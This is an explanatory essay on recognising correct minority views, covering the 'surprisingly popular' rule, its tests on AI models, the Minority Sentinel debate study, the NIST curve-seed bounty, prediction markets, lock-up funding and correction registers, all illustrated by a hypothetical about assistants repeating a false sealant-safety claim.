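*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that needs no track records. People give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will give each answer. The rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 90% of the building trade would call the sealant safe if it were safe, and 60% would still call it safe if it weren't, because they repeat what the assistants tell them. Most people say "safe" in both cases, so a majority vote can't show whether the sealant is safe. Suppose also that everyone knows these percentages and initially thinks the two cases are equally likely.

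Someone whose evidence suggests that the sealant is safe then puts the chance that it is safe at 60%, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people to say "safe". Someone whose evidence suggests that it fails puts that chance at 20%, and expects 66% to say "safe".

| | If the seal fails | If the seal holds |
|---|---|---|
| People who say "safe" | 60% | 90% |
| Average prediction of that share | 73% | 77% |
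| Answer that beats its prediction | "Fails" | "Safe" |

The rule gets both cases right because nobody is sure which case is real. Every prediction therefore falls between 60% and 90%, and the actual share is either above or below the predictions.

Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions to which two thirds of people answer yes with 67% confidence and one third answer no with 83% confidence. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, but a method that uses only votes and confidence has to treat the two alike. The predictions differ, because people expect on average that 81% will say yes to the first question and 42% will say yes to the second.

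The researchers tested the rule on 490 questions about American state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the art questions, an average professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time, because they all took into account that expensive works are rare. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to rate a work as expensive from 50% to about 25%.

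The rule also doesn't require a later event to settle the question, so people could use it for historical or legal disputes on which a bet could never pay out.

The "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more support than people predicted, needs people who can usefully predict what others think. The economist Aurelien Baillon told MIT's news office that if people just guess an even split, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. People could also cheat by predicting little support for the answer they want to win, although Prelec and colleagues suggest discouraging this by paying people for accurate predictions.

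A more basic problem is that there are only five sealant testers. If people predict that 98% of the trade will call the sealant safe, more than 2% must call it unsafe for the rule to pick that answer. In a trade of 50,000, that is more than 1,000 people. With five dissenters, "safe" would come out as surprisingly popular.

The rule can also endorse a mistaken minority. Suppose 20% of the trade believes a false rumour that a safe sealant gives off poison. They know they are outnumbered and predict that 80% of people will call it safe, while everyone else predicts 95%. The average prediction is 92%, but only 80% say "safe", so the rule endorses the rumour. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same numbers to show the rule correctly rejecting the majority's belief that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The proof behind the rule assumes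 that people reason correctly from real evidence, but people who believe rumours often don't.

### Whether the rule works on AI models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried the rule on five open models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters. They gave the models yes-or-no questions from four sets covering common sense, general facts, expert knowledge and future events. They collected 25 answers per question from each model, for a total of 125 votes, and asked the models what percentage of language models would answer yes.

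The models predicted each other's answers well, but their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. The rule depends on such predictions, but it also requires some models to answer correctly while predicting that the others will be wrong, and the researchers rarely found this pattern. No method of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer, and on questions about future events all the methods did about as well as a coin toss.

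The rule also seemed to change direction between subjects. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of what it recommended was right 80% of the time, while on the other sets the opposite did no better than chance. An overseer can't use such a rule without already knowing whether to follow it or do the opposite. However, the result on the expert questions is shaky, because there were only 35 of them and an appendix to the paper contradicts the main text by stating that the rule brought large gains there.

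In another experiment, researchers gave the models strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. The strings gave no basis for choosing, yet the choices of some pairs of models had a correlation of 0.35. Shared knowledge of facts learned in training therefore can't be the only reason models agree.

An earlier study, *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023), had more success adapting a related idea to the text of a single model. It raised accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The study used GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are now very old. Today's best models may be better at recognising questions that others will get wrong, so the rule deserves another test.

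A prediction of agreement might show which questions need checking, even if it can't pick the right answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using it to flag risky questions. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, which reports the same findings, recommends looking up evidence or asking a person in such cases. For the sealant, that would mean sending someone to an oven.

### Judging a minority by how it argues

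In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise correct minorities from how they behaved in a debate. Three AI models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions alone, debated them for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these (about a quarter).

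The researchers described each debate by 22 features. Some recorded whether the dissenter had kept its position, whether it had introduced new arguments and how often other agents had endorsed each side's reasoning. GPT-4o supplied eight of the features by judging the quality of the arguments without seeing the correct answer. A small program that isn't a language model then estimated the chance that the dissenter was right and overturned the vote if that chance was high enough.

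| Who decides the 686 split votes | Errors corrected | Right answers lost | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dissenter, always | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |
| GPT-4o, after reading the debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| A perfect judge | 175 | 0 | +9.98 points |

In the first row, mistaken dissenters outnumbered correct ones by 511 to 175, so trusting dissent for its own sake would be wrong more often than right. A sign that a dissenter is right is enough to justify overturning a vote only if it is at least about three times as common among correct dissenters as among mistaken ones. For example, if 60% of correct dissenters and 15% of mistaken ones point out an arithmetic slip, a dissenter who does so has a 58% chance of being right. If 30% of mistaken dissenters do so, the chance is only 41%, and the vote should stand.

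Minority Sentinel did best in mathematics, where it overturned 11 votes, all correctly. On common-sense questions it overturned five, two of them wrongly. The difference makes sense, because anyone who follows the working can see an arithmetic mistake, while two answers to a common-sense question can both sound reasonable.

In six of its nine mistakes, the majority was plainly right, but the dissenter behaved just as a correct one would. It held its position, brought in what looked like independent arguments and sounded confident. If funders started to reward persistence and confidence, people would soon learn to display them, because both are easy to produce.

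The gain is also slightly overstated, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using the same results that they then scored. The best single threshold for all six sets, also chosen in hindsight, gave a gain of 1.08 points. The program also needs to learn from hundreds of past disputes with known answers. An AI company might have enough of these for programming questions, but probably not for building products.

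### Matching the help to the failure

No method reliably recognises correct dissenters in advance. The safer remedies don't try to, and instead pay or publish only when somebody produces evidence that others can check. Different failures need different remedies, and the evidence for these varies a lot:

| What goes wrong | Possible remedy | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the error doesn't pay | Bounties | Real cases, but these don't show what would have happened without the money |
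| Correcting the error doesn't pay | Prediction markets | In wide use for forecasts, but a poor fit for questions like the sealant's |
| Backing ends too early | Funding that nobody can withdraw early | Supported by hedge fund records, only proposed for AI overseers |
| Informed parties wait for each other | Publishing together | Supported by theory and laboratory games, only proposed for AI errors |
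| Institutions punish disagreement | Auditors whom the audited firm neither picks nor pays | A field experiment in Gujarat |
| Overseers share the error | Checkers with different training or evidence | Tests on AI panels, with mixed results |
| No settlement event comes | Corrections that travel with citations | Only proposed for AI answers |

### A bounty that favoured neither side

In 2000 NIST, the American standards institute, published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of the internet relies on for encryption and digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed", a long number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. Some people suspected the agency of picking seeds that led to curves it could secretly break. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that they had some reason to, because the NSA had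 put a backdoor in another standard.

The usual, more innocent story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence about deserving a pay rise, and then forgotten the wording. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for recovering it. A group of engineers funded the prize of $12,288, which would triple to $36,864 if the winners gave it to a nonprofit (Robinson, 2026, *A Good Day for Cryptography*).

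The answer came in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the seeds came from timestamps, not a joke sentence. The NSA had started an ordinary random number generator from the computer's clock and used its output. Valsorda wrote a separate program that reproduced the seeds, and paid the prize to the nonprofit that Anthropic's team had chosen.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) also estimates how many options the NSA had for planting the suspected backdoor. The NSA made the seeds over two years, or about 63 million seconds. Even if it could pick any of those seconds and any of the first 16 usable curves that each one produced, it had only about a billion options. The best technique that critics had described for planting a weakness relied on choosing among 2^70 seeds, or about a billion trillion.

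The specialists who trusted the curves were therefore right and the people who distrusted them were mostly wrong, though nearly everyone had been wrong about the joke. The bounty rewarded any explanation that others could reproduce, so it would have paid just as much for proof of a backdoor. A bounty designed this way does not strengthen mistaken dissenters.

The prize money may not have led to the solution. The bounty had gone unclaimed for three years, and the ten people at Anthropic who worked on the problem gave the prize away. The company says it wanted to settle concerns about the standard. The bounty may have helped more by keeping attention on the question and defining what would count as an answer. Nobody knows why the NSA published only about half of the usable seeds, so part of the question is still open.

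A sealant bounty could pay for a repeatable measurement of the temperature at which the seal fails, whatever the result. The prize would have to be fairly large. If three equally good groups each spend $20,000 on tests and only the first to finish gets paid, each has a one in three chance of winning, so a prize below $60,000 loses them money on average. A false belief also won't attract a bounty unless somebody already doubts it.

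### What prediction markets can pay for

Where a market exists, being right can pay extremely well. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Alexander describes meeting the founder of a company whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the betting site Kalshi in seven months. But these markets cover only a small sample of questions of general interest, and traders exploit loopholes in the wording that decides who wins, as Alexander complains in a later essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

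Suppose a market did take bets on whether the regulator will withdraw its approval of the sealant within five years. The testers think this is 90% likely, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 40 cents. If the market limits each trader to $1,000, the testers can buy 2,500 contracts and expect a profit of $1,250. They would need to stake $16,000 to recover the $20,000 cost of their tests. Such limits protect people from ruinous losses, but they also stop a well-informed trader from earning enough to pay for research.

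A distant date causes a different problem. Suppose a market gives a 15% chance to an event that well-informed traders know won't happen within five years. They can pay 85 cents for a contract that is certain to pay $1 at the end, a return of 3.3% a year. A fee of 2 cents reduces this to 2.8%. If a savings account pays 4%, nobody has a reason to correct the price, and it can stay wrong for years even though betting against it carries no risk. A market could fix this by paying interest on the money it holds.

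### Funding that can't leave early

The remedy for impatient backers is to stop them from leaving. Hombert and Thesmar (2014), in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage*, studied hedge funds that do this. Some have a lock-up period, typically a year, during which new investors can't withdraw their money. Others allow withdrawals only at fixed intervals, such as once a quarter, or look for investors who don't react much to losses.

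They start from Shleifer and Vishny's model and let each fund choose how freely its investors can withdraw. A fund whose investors can't withdraw doesn't need a cash reserve, so it can invest everything while the price is low, but it has to accept lower fees. The funds most willing to accept lower fees are those whose trades could lose the most before prices recover, and these funds also have the most to gain from the recovery.

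The model therefore predicts that protected funds will do better than others after a bad year but no better after a good one, and that their returns will swing more. Hombert and Thesmar found all three patterns in two databases of hedge funds, including when they compared funds of similar size, age and strategy. The second pattern counts against the simpler explanation that protected funds just have better managers, because they should then also do better after good years.

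This evidence is still observational. The funds chose their own terms, and part of the pattern arises because funds with riskier trades choose more protection. The theory also covers only prices that are too low, so it does not apply directly to short sellers of overpriced shares. There is good evidence that some arbitrageurs can hold their positions until prices recover, but weaker evidence that any particular fund would gain from a lock-up.

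A foundation could give the testers a five-year grant instead of renewing it every year, so that it can't drop a good group whose findings are unpopular. The drawback is that it can't drop a bad group either. If it gives ten groups $100,000 a year each and two turn out to be incompetent, yearly grants might have let it drop those two after the first year and save $800,000 of its $5 million.

The foundation could reduce this drawback by keeping the right to end a grant for reasons such as fabricating data or refusing to let anyone repeat the group's tests, but not for disagreeing with the assistants. Even then, a one-year lock-up, as is usual in hedge funds, would be too short for a seal that takes a decade to fail.

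### Publishing together

The insurer and the university laboratory have enough money, but each is afraid of speaking alone. In the earlier example, the insurer lost 10 units if it spoke alone and gained 5 if both spoke, so speaking was worthwhile only if it thought the laboratory was more than two-thirds likely to join in.

Suppose instead that they can both send their findings to a neutral body, such as a standards institute, which publishes nothing until at least two organisations have reported. If only the insurer reports, it loses nothing unless its report leaks. With a 5% chance of a leak, its expected loss in that case is 0.5 units, so it should report if it thinks the laboratory is more than 9% likely to do the same. The joint publication would be a synchronising event, and waiting for enough reports reduces the risk that an early, weak attempt makes the consensus look stronger.

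Security researchers already do something a little similar with software flaws. They tell the maker privately and agree on a publication date, which gives the maker time to fix the flaw and a reason not to ignore it. An AI company that received the sealant reports a month before publication could check them and correct its assistant the day they came out.

Mistaken groups could use this system too. Two organisations that bought the same faulty model of thermometer would confirm each other's error, and two that had discussed their suspicions might see what they expected. The neutral body should ask for measurements that each group made separately, and publish them with the conclusion. A higher minimum, such as five reports, would keep out more errors but would delay correct findings that few people are equipped to make.

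### Corrections that travel with citations

If nobody hears that a seal failed, a correction has to reach the places where the false answer appears. Journal retractions often fail to do this.

One proposal is to attach the correction to the claim's source and have software pass it on. If a public register marks the manufacturer's leaflet as disputed and links to the testers' measurements, an assistant that traces nine web pages back to the leaflet can discount all nine and tell the contractor about the dispute. Hu's projects on retracted research try to do something similar for scientific papers. The method fails when a page doesn't name its source, and many pages don't.

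People would also be tempted to misuse a register. The manufacturer could mark the testers' report as disputed, and a campaigner could mark every product she disliked the same way. If assistants treated all such entries alike, they would soon have to ignore them or doubt everything. To limit this, the register could require each entry to include a method and a result, and let anyone who repeats the test add what they found. The sealant entry might then list one leaflet not based on any test, along with five failed samples and the oven temperature used to test them.
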